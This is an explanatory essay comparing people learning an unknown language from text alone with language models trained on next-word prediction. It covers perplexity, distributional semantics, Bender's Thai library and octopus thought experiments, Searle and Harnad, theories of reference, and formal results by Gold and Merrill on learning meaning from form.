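# Learning an unknown language from text alone: people compared with language models trained by next-word prediction

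## The comparison and the terms it needs

A language model, a program that begins with no knowledge of any language, learns to write fluent prose in dozens of them mainly by predicting the next word of text. A person who opens a book in an unknown language and script can see which marks occur, how often, and in what order. But nothing on the page connects a mark with a thing or an action, and a whole library of such books seems to offer the person only more marks.

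Some people conclude from the comparison that the program cannot understand what it writes, since the reader in the library could not. Others conclude that text contains more information than the reader supposes. Both arguments depend on how much of a learner's success comes from the text, and how much from word meanings and other knowledge that the learner already had.

### Predicting the next word

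A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) uses the example "so long and thanks for". A model might give *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

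The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English words mostly stay whole, because English makes up so much of the training text, but a twelve-word German title in the textbook becomes 27 tokens. Each token then gets an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. A neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn the embeddings of the text so far into a probability for each possible next token. Training starts from random weights, so at first the model "spews nonsense" (Quanta Magazine, *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?*, 2025).

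Training then compares each prediction with the token that comes next in the text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the next token is *all*, the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.8, and if it is *that*, the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. The penalty would be zero if the model had given the right token a probability of 1. A procedure called gradient descent then makes a small change to each weight, including the embeddings, to lower the penalty. Training repeats this for billions of tokens or more, and no one tells the model at any step what a word means.

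Researchers usually report the quality of prediction as perplexity. If a model gives a text of N tokens the overall probability P, its perplexity on that text is (1/P)^(1/N), which is the same as raising e to the average penalty. The chapter *N-gram Language Models* in the same textbook gives the example of a language with three colour words. A model that gives every colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives *red* 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", because it gave four of the five words a high probability. Perplexity is higher on real prose. Simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* had a perplexity of 962 on new articles when they used only the frequency of each word, 170 when they also used the preceding word, and 109 when they used the two preceding words.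 The chapter warns that lower perplexity does not guarantee better translation or speech recognition, though the two usually go together.

### Three sentences in an invented language

The puzzle survives if the library shrinks to three sentences: "mip dax lor", "mip dax fen" and "tob dax lor".

A simple learner might count only which word follows which. *Mip* opens two sentences in three, and *tob* opens the other. *Dax* always comes next, followed by *lor* two times in three and *fen* once. Multiplying these frequencies gives "tob dax fen" a probability of 1/3 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/9, although the library does not contain that sentence. Choosing each word at random from the five would give it 1/125. The learner gives zero probability to 121 of the 125 possible three-word strings, including "dax fen mip". Its perplexity on "tob dax fen" is the cube root of 9, about 2.1, compared with 5 for random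 guessing.

A different learner could read the same lines and rule the new sentence out. Suppose it predicts each word from the two before it. It has seen "tob dax" once, followed by *lor*, so it gives *fen* a probability of zero. If "tob dax fen" is good usage, the first learner does better because it ignores the opening word when it guesses the last one. Even in this tiny case, part of the first learner's success comes from a disposition to treat some differences as unimportant, which it did not get from the text.

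The counts also sort the words into classes. *Mip* and *tob* come before *dax*, while *lor* and *fen* come after it. But the counts would be the same whether the lines meant "dogs chase cats, dogs chase mice, foxes chase cats" or were a list of condiments with *dax* for "and" (salt and pepper, salt and vinegar, oil and pepper).

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman ran essentially a larger version of this exercise. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words by filling templates, such as a human noun, a verb of eating and a food noun, with words from a list of 29. Elman replaced each word with an arbitrary code of 31 binary digits, chosen so that no code resembled another, and trained a small network to predict each next code, in six passes through the sequence. He then averaged the network's internal activity for each word and grouped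 words with similar averages. The grouping separated verbs from nouns and animate nouns from inanimate ones, with distinct clusters for people, animals, foods and breakable objects.

Elman named those clusters himself, and pointed out that the network had nothing that would "ground" its categories in the real world. The sentence frames had also built the categories into the text, far more cleanly than ordinary prose would. Elman credits Tony Plate with the concern that averaging over contexts can make words of one class look alike even if the network has learned nothing, so a proper check would group the individual occurrences of words rather than their averages.

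### The company of words

Linguists call the regularity behind such results the distributional hypothesis: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In 1954, the American linguist Zellig Harris observed that *oculist* and *eye-doctor* share nearly all their contexts, while *oculist* and *lawyer* share only some. He proposed that difference in meaning corresponds roughly to difference in context.

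A computer can apply the idea by counting. Jurafsky and Martin, in the 2025 draft of their chapter on embeddings, tabulate how often certain words appear within a few words of each other in Wikipedia. *Cherry* appears near *pie* 442 times and near *computer* twice. *Strawberry* appears near *pie* 60 times and never near *computer*. *Digital* appears near *pie* five times and near *computer* 1,670 times. Each word's row of counts is a crude embedding, and the rows for the two fruits resemble each other.

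The same chapter has a second example that looks similar but works differently. A reader who does not know the word *ongchoi* finds that it is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it goes over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces. Having seen spinach and chard in such sentences, the reader can guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. The guess draws on the distributional pattern, but the reader can make it only because they already know what spinach is. If every word in those sentences were replaced with an invented one, the reader could still learn that one unknown word behaves like another, but not that either refers to a vegetable.

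Harris's method in *Discourse Analysis* (1952) does not require the analyst to know what any particular element means, and it gives no new information about those meanings. The slogan that engineers like to quote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) compares the two men. Harris wanted a linguistics that worked from the arrangement of linguistic elements alone. Firth, who took much from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, started from the "context of situation", which includes the people and objects present when someone speaks. A learner with only text would miss much of what Firth meant by "company".

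Magnus Sahlgren makes a case for the stricter view in *The distributional hypothesis* (2008). He argues that distribution fully accounts for linguistic meaning, provided one accepts the method's structuralist assumptions, on which a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Most of the disagreement is about whether to accept those assumptions.

### Form, meaning and grounding

Bender (2024), a linguist and prominent critic of the claim that language models understand, defines form as marks on a page, pixels or bytes, or movements of the speech organs. She defines meaning as a relation between such forms and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. Grounding is whatever connects a word to perception, to action or to other people's responses. By these definitions, a learner that has only form is supposed to learn meaning without ever observing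 what the forms relate to.

Other writers use "meaning" differently. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, distinguish reference (the things an utterance picks out), sense (the thought it evokes) and the meaning a speaker intends on a given occasion. In an example they take from Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" at a workmate. The word conventionally means a slab, but the workmate understands from the building site that the builder wants someone to bring one. A transcript of the shout leaves out the site unless someone also described it.

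Another tradition identifies meaning with conceptual role, the part a word plays in inference and in relation to other concepts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) surveys the debate and cites Piantadosi and Hill for the view that a model trained on text can capture important aspects of meaning in this sense. Xie and Alanwar themselves use the analogy of a codebook, in which text contains the entries' index numbers and the relations among them, while the content of the entries comes from the senses.

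So the choice of definition settles some of the dispute before any evidence is considered. The learner of the toy language can treat *mip* and *tob* as interchangeable, which gives it a little structure that a conceptual role might build on, but it has no reference.

### Four learners

Arguments about the library often shift from one kind of learner to another. At least four kinds come up, and they differ in their prior knowledge and in the input they receive.

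| Learner | Brings | Receives | What learning changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Human senses and a human brain, but no words | Speech, together with people, objects and responses | Lasting memory |
| Adult alone with foreign books | A first language, knowledge of the world, expectations about books | Text only | Lasting memory |
| Model with random weights | A network design and a way of cutting text into tokens | A huge body of text, with a correction after each token | Weights |
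| Trained model with a new language in its prompt | Whatever training left in its weights, often many languages | A limited amount of text, perhaps with translations | Temporary internal activity; the weights stay fixed |

People most often compare language models with infants, which is probably the least apt comparison. Bender (2025) calls it misleading because children learn in "socially rich" interaction, while a language model's only input is form. For example, an infant hears "ball" while somebody rolls one.

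The adult has no such help but already knows another language. According to Xie and Alanwar, a 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 dictionary headwords. An adult can also guess that a short line at the top of a page is a title, or that a column of signs is a list of prices, and then look for evidence. Bender's thought experiment about the National Library of Thailand tests this kind of learner.

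A model with random weights knows no words, but its design already favours some languages over others. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which Julie Kallini and colleagues trained copies of a network on ordinary English and on a dozen altered versions of it, most of them made by shuffling the words of each sentence. The model trained on ordinary English learned faster and predicted better than nearly all the others. The exception was a model trained on a version that moved a verb's singular or plural marking four words later. It predicted about as well overall but did clearly worse on a test of the marking itself. In an earlier study, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers had found that an older type of network learned such altered languages almost as well as real ones, so the preference seems to come from particular designs rather than from training on prediction.

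A trained model can still learn from its prompt. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning. It changes no weights, and what the model has learned is lost when the conversation ends. Elman's network showed an early form of this. Elman froze its weights and used an invented word, *zog*, wherever *man* would have appeared in 10,000 new sentences. The network's internal activity for *zog* took the place that *man* had held among the other words. This was possible only because the network had already been trained on the surrounding words, much as with ongchoi.

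The usual comparison is between the adult in the library and the model in training. Both are given only text, but the adult already knows a language and the model doesn't, and the model gets far more text than anyone could read. In this respect, the adult is more like a trained model that meets a new language in its prompt. If the adult fails, that doesn't show that a model starting from random weights must fail too. And a chatbot that copes with a new language from a few pages hasn't done so from text alone in the sense that matters for the puzzle, because it already knew other languages.

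### What current models receive besides text

Few leading language models are now trained by next-word prediction alone. Next-word prediction on a large body of text produces a base model, which may not follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which a base model, asked to translate "The small dog" into French, replied in English that the small dog had crossed the road. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, then train it to give answers that human or machine judges prefer. After that, they use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems that a program can check.

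Cheng and Cotterell regard human preference judgements as information about successful communication that raw text lacks. If grounding includes other people's responses, these judgements are a limited form of grounding, though a ranking of two answers gives little information about what a slab is. The later stages of training do not solve the puzzle either. The textbook attributes the models' remarkable performance on language tasks to knowledge from the first stage, and suggests that instruction training mostly teaches a general readiness to follow instructions.

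Many models also take in more than text from the start. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists images, audio and video alongside text and code in the first stage of training, and Google's training-data summary for Gemma 4 gives a similar list. By contrast, Anthropic's (2026) summary for Claude Opus 5 marks video and audio as not applicable. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 mentions synthetic data generated by other models, so some of the training text may indirectly reflect feedback that an earlier model received.

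For a study of unknown languages, the contents of the training text matter as much as the pictures. Developers of open models train mainly on Common Crawl, a series of snapshots of the web with billions of pages each. Snapshots that large almost certainly include online dictionaries, language lessons and pages that exist in two languages. Anthropic deliberately includes smaller languages such as Basque and Breton. Instruction training also includes direct translations. For example, one of the textbook's samples pairs "No tenía lavandería" with "It didn't have a laundry facility."

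Bilingual dictionaries would help the adult in the library learn the unknown language because the adult can already read one of the two columns. For a network with random weights, both columns are unknown symbols, so the pairing is just another pattern in the text. It becomes useful for translation only as the network learns how the words in each column are used elsewhere.

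## Thought experiments about a reader who has only foreign text

The best-known library thought experiment in this debate is set in the National Library of Thailand. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, the slides for a bioethics lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, Bender (2023) asks the audience to imagine being alone there with unlimited time and plenty of good Thai food. In her scenario, she has removed every document that contains a picture or any text in another language. She asks whether a visitor who knows no Thai could learn it there, and if so, how.

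### What the visitor might try

In her thought experiment, Bender removes illustrated encyclopedias, which would help the reader because a picture beside a word connects the word with a thing. She also removes scientific articles that keep some English terms, since one familiar term can reveal the topic of a whole page.

The visitor could also look in the Thai text itself for strings of letters that recur throughout, and guess that these are function morphemes, grammatical elements like English *the*, *of* or *-ing*. Even finding these strings would take patience, because Thai script puts no spaces between words. With a list of probable function morphemes, the visitor still wouldn't know which of them means "not".

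A more promising plan is to hunt for the Thai translation of a book the visitor knows well. Someone who knew the first chapter of Genesis, for example, might look near the start of a thick book for a passage in which the same refrain comes back six times. Such a book would still be on the shelves, since it contains only Thai. Once the visitor had found it, their memory of the English would serve as the other half of a bilingual text. (The last suggestion on the slide is to relax and enjoy the food.)

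Bender concludes that only the strategies that bring in external information work, and that nobody can learn meaning from form alone. Language models such as the one behind ChatGPT train on form alone, to mimic the way people use language, so in her view they haven't understood it, though it is easy to imagine that they have. She argues that their output seems to make sense because the people reading it make sense of it.

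"External information" covers two different things here. Pictures and English terms are in the books, and Bender can remove those books from the library. The visitor's memory of Genesis and knowledge that languages have function morphemes are in the visitor's head, and Bender can't remove them. So the thought experiment doesn't establish that the visitor would fail, only that any success would be due to something other than the Thai text. That is a fair way to attribute success, but it means that no human success in the library could count against her conclusion, because every adult brings some knowledge along.

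Text is also hard to separate completely from the world. Thai has its own numerals, and a visitor who found a book with Thai page numbers could work out the digits in a few minutes by turning the pages. This depends on prior knowledge that people number pages, and on physical pages that the visitor can see and count.

### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

Searle's (1980) Chinese Room is the oldest thought experiment similar to the Thai library, though it isn't about learning. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is only "meaningless squiggles". He then receives a second batch, along with rules in English for correlating it with the first. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like those of a Chinese speaker, even though he still knows no Chinese.

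Searle argues that running the right program is not enough to give a machine a mind. *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), the paper in which he introduced the room, denies in its abstract that running a program is ever sufficient for intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something. His objection concerns the kind of thing the learner is, so adding cameras and microphones wouldn't help. They would supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarises the argument. Bender's objection is instead to what the learner receives, and a picture book would have made a great difference to the visitor in Bangkok.

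Ten years later, the psychologist Stevan Harnad moved the discussion to learning. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* compares a machine that only manipulates symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every unknown word is defined by other unknown words. Harnad gives two versions of the case. A learner who already has a first language might make some progress, and Harnad grants that decipherers of ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on the languages and the world they know. A learner with no first language has no such knowledge to draw on, and Harnad thinks the task is impossible. The visitor in Bangkok is in the first situation, and a model that starts with random weights is in the second.

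*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), a later paper that Harnad co-wrote, adds that the regress stops once the learner knows enough of the defining words. The visitor knows tens of thousands of English words, but none of them appears in a Thai definition, so at first they don't help. A few secure links between the two languages could quickly make them useful.

It isn't clear whether Harnad's argument applies to language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he aimed it only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, and hoped that neural networks would be part of the solution. But he wanted the networks to connect symbols with sensory input, which a network trained only on text doesn't do. Searle, unlike Harnad, meant his argument to cover neural networks too.

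The octopus thought experiment brought language models into this discussion. It came out of a long Twitter argument in 2018 about whether anyone can learn meaning from form. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces that argument back to a blog post. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands with a telegraph cable between them. O, a "hyper-intelligent" octopus who has never seen either island, taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time he can predict B's replies with great accuracy. He may also notice that some words occur in similar contexts and treat them as roughly interchangeable. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

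O handles small talk well because A wants little more than company, and a coherent reply is good enough. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B's attempt to build it went. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. He may notice that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", and send that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has no idea what to say. Bender and Koller observe that he would fail the test at this point, except that the bear eats A before she notices.

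Searle assumes that the room gives perfect answers, but Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it can't connect words with the world, and this will show in new situations. In December 2019 they gave A's plea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

That illustration no longer works well, because today's chatbots handle bears, sticks and home-made catapults without difficulty. *Linguistic semantics and NLP*, slides from a class of Bender's at the University of Washington in May 2023, already includes a student's remark that GPT-4 gives more suitable answers about the bear. Bender's side has two decent replies. The first is that these chatbots have had training beyond raw text. The second is that the web contains a great deal of advice about bears, so the request isn't new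 to them as it was to the octopus, whose cable had never carried any.

But Bender and Koller also reject the idea that more text could make the difference. They argue that people constantly find new things to say, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This assumes that a learner without access to meaning can only memorise. The learner in the three-sentence library of *mip*, *dax* and *lor* had memorised very little, yet it gave a sensible probability to a sentence it had never seen. Only real experiments, not the octopus thought experiment, can show how far that kind of generalisation goes. If models go on passing the tests, anyone defending the argument has to fall back on Searle's position that a system can say all the right things without understanding them.

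Bender and Koller include two smaller cases that show more precisely what they think is missing. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, and then has to give the output of a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to show which text goes with which photograph, and then has to answer questions such as how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. They call these tests "ridiculous" and say that this is the point, because the tests are unfair in requiring what the training data lacks.

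Unit tests, which the paper itself mentions, weaken the Java case. These are short checks stating that a certain input should give a certain output, and much of the code on GitHub includes them. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It isn't clear why it would need that equipment. If a line of code states that adding 2 and 4 should give 6, a model that has learned to add will predict the "6" better than one that hasn't, so next-word prediction already rewards it for learning what the program does. Programs are a special case, though, because Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and people can write both of those down, which they can't do with a physical object such as a mango.

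### The argument in steps

Without the scenery, Harnad, Bender and Koller share roughly this argument:

1. The learner receives only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
3. To learn such a relation, a learner needs evidence about the things outside language as well as about the forms.
4. Form alone doesn't provide enough of this evidence.
5. So a learner that receives only form, and brings no such evidence with it, can't learn meaning.
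6. A language model that trains only on text is a learner of this kind.
7. So it doesn't learn meaning.

Searle would accept the last line but doesn't need most of the others, because he thinks a learner with excellent evidence would still be running a program.

The fourth step depends on the word "enough", because form does give some evidence about the world. A and B write about coconuts because there are coconuts on the islands, and if the islands had been covered in snow, the messages would have been different. Bender and Koller agree that whatever O learned is a reflection of what A and B intended to communicate, and they describe the signal as not "sufficient". How much a pattern of text narrows down what the text is about is a matter of degree. Formal results on what text can determine bear on that question more directly than the library or any other story, and a person's feeling of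 blankness in front of a page of Thai doesn't measure it.

The sixth step has become less true with time. Bender and Koller restrict their claim to systems trained only to predict strings. They say it doesn't apply to a model that also learns from data such as reading-comprehension sets, where people have marked how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also accept that a model given some kind of grounding could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the added data represents what speakers intend. Bender's 2023 slides nevertheless describe language models as "trained with just form" in a lecture about ChatGPT, whose developers had also used human ratings of its answers. She brings up the ratings in a Carnegie Council interview, *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender* (2024), as an example of exploitative work, but doesn't discuss whether they count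 as evidence about meaning.

### Is the visitor a fair stand-in for a model?

Someone who accepts every step of the argument might still doubt that the library illustrates it well, because the visitor differs from a model in ways unrelated to form and meaning.

One difference between the visitor and a language model is memory. Bender gives the visitor unlimited time but an ordinary human mind. If the books use 20,000 different words, a table of how often each word follows each other word would have 400 million cells. A person who looked at one cell every second, without sleeping, would need nearly 13 years to get through it. The visitor has time for that, but no person could keep the whole table in mind while reading a sentence. A model's weights hold something like a compressed version of it. So the visitor might fail for lack of memory and patience, even if the patterns in the books were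 quite informative.

Bender answers this with the octopus, O. O is as clever as the story needs him to be and can listen for as long as he likes, and Bender and Koller say that the amount of form makes no difference. This rules out limited memory as the explanation for failure. The Thai library is persuasive because people can picture themselves in it, getting nowhere, but nobody can picture what a creature with a perfect memory of every book there would notice. Anyone who is sure that O would fail gets that confidence from the step-by-step argument, so the story isn't separate evidence for that argument.

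Thai speakers who know no English understand Thai without being able to translate it into English. Yet when people imagine failing to learn Thai, they mostly imagine being unable to say in English what a page means. After a thousand years, the visitor might be able to continue any Thai story in good style, spot the wrong word in a recipe and answer written Thai questions in Thai, but still be unable to translate a line. On the usual test, translation into a first language, this person would get the same score as someone who had just arrived.

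Bender can reply that she doesn't define meaning in terms of translation. The octopus fails because he couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects, and the Thai speaker with no English could. This is a good reply about reference, but it doesn't address everything else the thousand-year visitor can do. In the Carnegie Council interview, Bender says that people can hardly see words in a language they know well without perceiving their meaning, while an unfamiliar script lets them see form on its own. She uses this to explain why fluent output fools people. But it describes the visitor's first morning in the library, so she can't use it to show what the visitor would experience after a thousand years of practice.

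The visitor also thinks, and all the suggested strategies are plans that a person would carry out deliberately, by looking for particular things, comparing them and drawing conclusions. Training a model involves no plan of this kind, only small changes to a great many weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people who dismiss models as mere predictors confuse the process that shapes a system with what the system does once it has taken shape. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction. At a lower level, according to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by trying to predict what the senses will deliver next and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. But someone doing a sum isn't thinking about sex or about predicting what their senses will deliver.

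Alexander places next-word prediction at this same level, the learning process. That process can build mechanisms that look quite unlike prediction. His example comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how their model Claude determines where to break a line of text. They found that it represents quantities such as the position in the line as points on curves that twist through six dimensions, and compares the quantities by rotating the curves. A person thinking about how to predict line breaks would not come up with this method.

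The argument in Alexander's essay also applies to the Thai library, though the essay doesn't discuss it. The visitor can't think of a conscious strategy, but training a model corresponds to the slow change in the brain's connections while a person reads, which happens whether or not they have a plan. A child learns grammar without drawing up lists of frequent strings. So the visitor's failure to think of a strategy is weak evidence about what a long process of weight changes could produce.

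Bender's side can accept nearly all of this, because her argument is about what the learner receives and would apply to any learning process. Alexander's analogy also fails at the point that matters to her. In his account, the brain predicts sights, sounds and pain, as when a person meets a tiger, while a text-only model predicts the word *tiger*. Alexander is aware of this difference between tokens and sense data and leaves it for another essay. His argument weakens the claim that a system trained to predict words can contain only word statistics, but it doesn't address whether text contains enough information to build a model of tigers.

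The visitor has a first language and years of living in the world to draw on, while a model starting from random weights has neither. Bender's supporters can therefore argue that if even the visitor gets stuck, the model must be in a far worse position. That argument would work if the visitor had every advantage, but the model gets far more practice than any visitor could. The visitor could train in the same way, by covering the next word with a card, guessing, and looking. But at one guess every five seconds for twelve hours a day, a billion guesses would take about 317 years, and a model's training involves more guesses than that.

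Bender and Koller reply that practice at predicting form only makes a system better at predicting form, and they point to how children learn. Children learn words when they and an adult are attending to the same thing and both know it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. English-learning infants learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. In *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, Bender adds that once people have learned a language this way, they can use it with someone who doesn't share their surroundings. On this account, people can learn from books because they learned to talk first.

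The evidence on children is good, but it may not support the conclusion. Telling Mandarin sounds apart is a matter of form. If infants can't learn even that from recordings, they need company to learn form, whereas models learn the forms of dozens of languages from text alone. The need for company therefore seems to be a fact about infants, and we can't safely infer from it what a very different learner would need.

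### What meaning requires

Much of the disagreement that remains is about the second step, that meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, M ⊆ E × I. Each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression e with an intent i that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding means recovering i from e. An expression also has a conventional meaning s, which stays the same from one occasion to the next. A language links expressions to their conventional meanings through a second relation, C ⊆ E × S. A speaker with an intent i picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the occasion. The listener works out s, then uses what they know about the situation and the speaker to guess i. For example, when a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that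 the photographer wants them to tuck a hand inside their coat.

On this account, the visitor doesn't understand Thai. They know that people wrote these books for a purpose and can guess what it was, but understanding also requires a way to check those guesses, which they lack. The model is worse off because it has no intents of its own and has never taken part in an exchange where someone else's became clear. In the Carnegie Council interview, Bender says that people interpret words by imagining the mind behind them, and that they do the same with ChatGPT even though no mind is there.

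It is unclear how far "outside language" an intent has to be. Bender and Koller allow intents about bank accounts, computer file systems and purely hypothetical worlds, none of which are physical objects. Guessing what a writer is trying to do probably also helps to predict the writer's next word, so training on text could lead a model to represent intents. Bender and Koller call the attempt to reconstruct intents from form alone "hopeless", but they mention a result that would seem to contradict their conclusion: a system that learned from unpaired texts in two languages to translate as well as systems trained on paired ones. They would then have to say that good translation doesn't require understanding.

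Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), begin from a different tradition, in which reference doesn't depend on what is in the speaker's head. Someone may know nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano except that he came up with certain axioms, and even that may be false, since the credit arguably belongs to Richard Dedekind. They still refer to Peano when they say "Peano", because the name was passed to them through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. If ants happened to trace the same letters in the sand, the letters would refer to nobody. A model's words, unlike the ants' tracks, come from text that people wrote, which has the right sort of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude, with some caution, that a model's words may well refer even if it has only ever received text.

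On this view, a visitor who copies the name of a Thai king into a sentence, intending to use the word in whatever way Thai writers use it, may have referred to the king without knowing that the word is a name. This slightly odd result means that reference is easy to achieve, even for someone who understands almost nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen challenge the idea that a learner has to discover the connection between word and world for itself, when the community may already have supplied it. They don't claim that a model which refers to Peano thereby understands anything about him.

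Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy focus on this gap in their 2024 rejoinder, *On the referential capacity of language models*. They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, chiefly names such as "Peano", but object to extending it to reference in general. They are internalists, who explain meaning mainly by what goes on in a speaker's mind. On this view, a word's history can't replace the concepts that a speaker brings to it, and both the visitor copying out a king's name and the model printing "Peano" could have the history without the concepts. The rejoinder seems right that a name requires little, since "Peano" needs only a bearer and a chain of users. It is much less clear what the equivalent would be for "not" or "almost", the words that the visitor found first but couldn't use.

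David Chalmers, in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), examines an assumption behind much discussion of grounding, that a being without senses couldn't think at all. He discusses a thought experiment by the medieval philosopher Avicenna about a man who comes into existence floating in empty space, with no sensations, and who nonetheless knows that he exists. Chalmers argues that such a pure thinker is possible and might reason about mathematics, among other things. If so, a text-only model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it can't think or understand, though the argument doesn't show that it can, and Chalmers doesn't claim otherwise. His argument has little bearing on the visitor to the library, who has senses and already thinks, only not in Thai. Because the visitor has always had grounding, the library should be used with care as a picture of a mind without it.

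The text-only learner's best chance of learning meaning lies in conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to other concepts. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that these relations make up much of what people know when they know a word. Many words, such as "justice", have nothing to point at. Someone who knows that a debt is something one person owes another, that paying it ends it, and that a lender can forgive it knows most of what the word means. Piantadosi and Hill think language models have probably captured some of this, but they say that checking requires examining a model's internal states rather than its training data or training objective, because conceptual roles are relations among those states. If they are right, no thought experiment about what a learner receives could settle what it has learned.

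On this account, a visitor who has just arrived and has only a list of frequent strings knows almost nothing of what Thai means. A visitor who has been reading for a thousand years and can tell which Thai sentences follow from which others knows a good part of the meaning, and lacks only its connection to English and to things in the world such as mangos. A language model can be anywhere between the two, depending on what it has learned in training.

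Bender and Koller object that meaning can't consist only of relations among representations, because this leaves out the purpose of language, which is to convey intents to other people. An older worry is that the same pattern of relations might fit more than one subject, as the three-sentence library fitted both animals that chase each other and a list of condiments. The worry is justified for three sentences, but a national library contains millions of sentences about debts, kings, recipes and floods, and a mistaken reading of the whole would have to make them all consistent with one another.

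## Mathematical results on what text alone can determine

Mathematicians studied what text can teach about grammar before they studied what it can teach about meaning. In *Language identification in the limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold imagined a learner who sees one grammatical sentence after another, is never told that a string is ungrammatical, and guesses a grammar after each sentence. The learner succeeds if it makes only a finite number of wrong guesses and then keeps the right grammar. Gold proved that no learner can do this for every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. Suppose every sentence is the word *dax* repeated, either up to some maximum number of times or without limit. If there is no limit, a learner that always takes the longest sentence so far as the maximum will keep changing its guess forever. A learner that settles on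 "no limit" when there is a maximum will never see a sentence that corrects it. But if speakers produce sentences with stable frequencies, a learner that has seen five *dax*es in a row a million times, and never six, has good evidence that the maximum is five. The learner also no longer has to name the exact grammar. It only has to estimate how likely each sentence is, which next-word prediction trains a model to do.

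### Asking whether two expressions are equal

Gold's learner has to learn only the form of a language. The first theorems about meaning came out of the argument over Java, in which Bender and Koller had allowed that unit tests might give a learner some evidence of what programs do. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could achieve at best with such evidence. Their learner can pick any two expressions and any context, ask whether the two have the same value there, and always get a true answer, so it doesn't depend on which tests appear in the code. It has to use these answers to build a representation of each expression, so that comparing two representations shows whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the language's meaning.

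Emulation is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In simple arithmetic, 2+6 is 8 on its own and still 8 inside 2+6+4. The learner can go through all possible strings, shortest first, and ask whether each one equals 2+6. The first string that does is 8, so the learner represents 2+6 by the position of 8 in the list. It represents 4+4 by the same position and 2+7 by a different one. This procedure is extremely slow, but it always finishes, and a version that needs more computation works for other relations, such as one expression entailing another. The learner ends up knowing which sums are equal, but not how numbers relate to the world, such as that 8 is the number of legs a spider has.

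Emulation can become impossible if values change with context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of tiny programs in which a function, leq(), returns True if a number n is less than a hidden number M. Each program contains the value of n, which varies between programs. M is the same throughout a language, never appears as a numeral, and may be any whole number or infinity. The learner must work out when leq() has the same value as True.

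Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and the answer is "equal" each time. M might be infinite, and the answer will always be "equal", or M might be 1,000,001, and the answer will change at n = 1,000,001. After any finite number of "equal" answers, M could still be either finite or infinite, so no procedure that stops after finitely many questions can be right in every case. An English version of the puzzle uses the sentences "There is a number. Five is less than it."

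This problem resembles the one in the *dax* language, where an unlimited case is also hard to tell apart from limited ones, and it depends on equally strict rules. The learner must never make a mistake, however large n gets. If n never went above a million, about twenty questions would be enough, because each one could halve the range where M might lie. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key. A learner that knew M from the start could evaluate every program, so a changing value doesn't by itself prevent learning. The learner fails because it starts with infinitely many candidate languages and no reason to favour one over another. Some prior knowledge about M would let it succeed.

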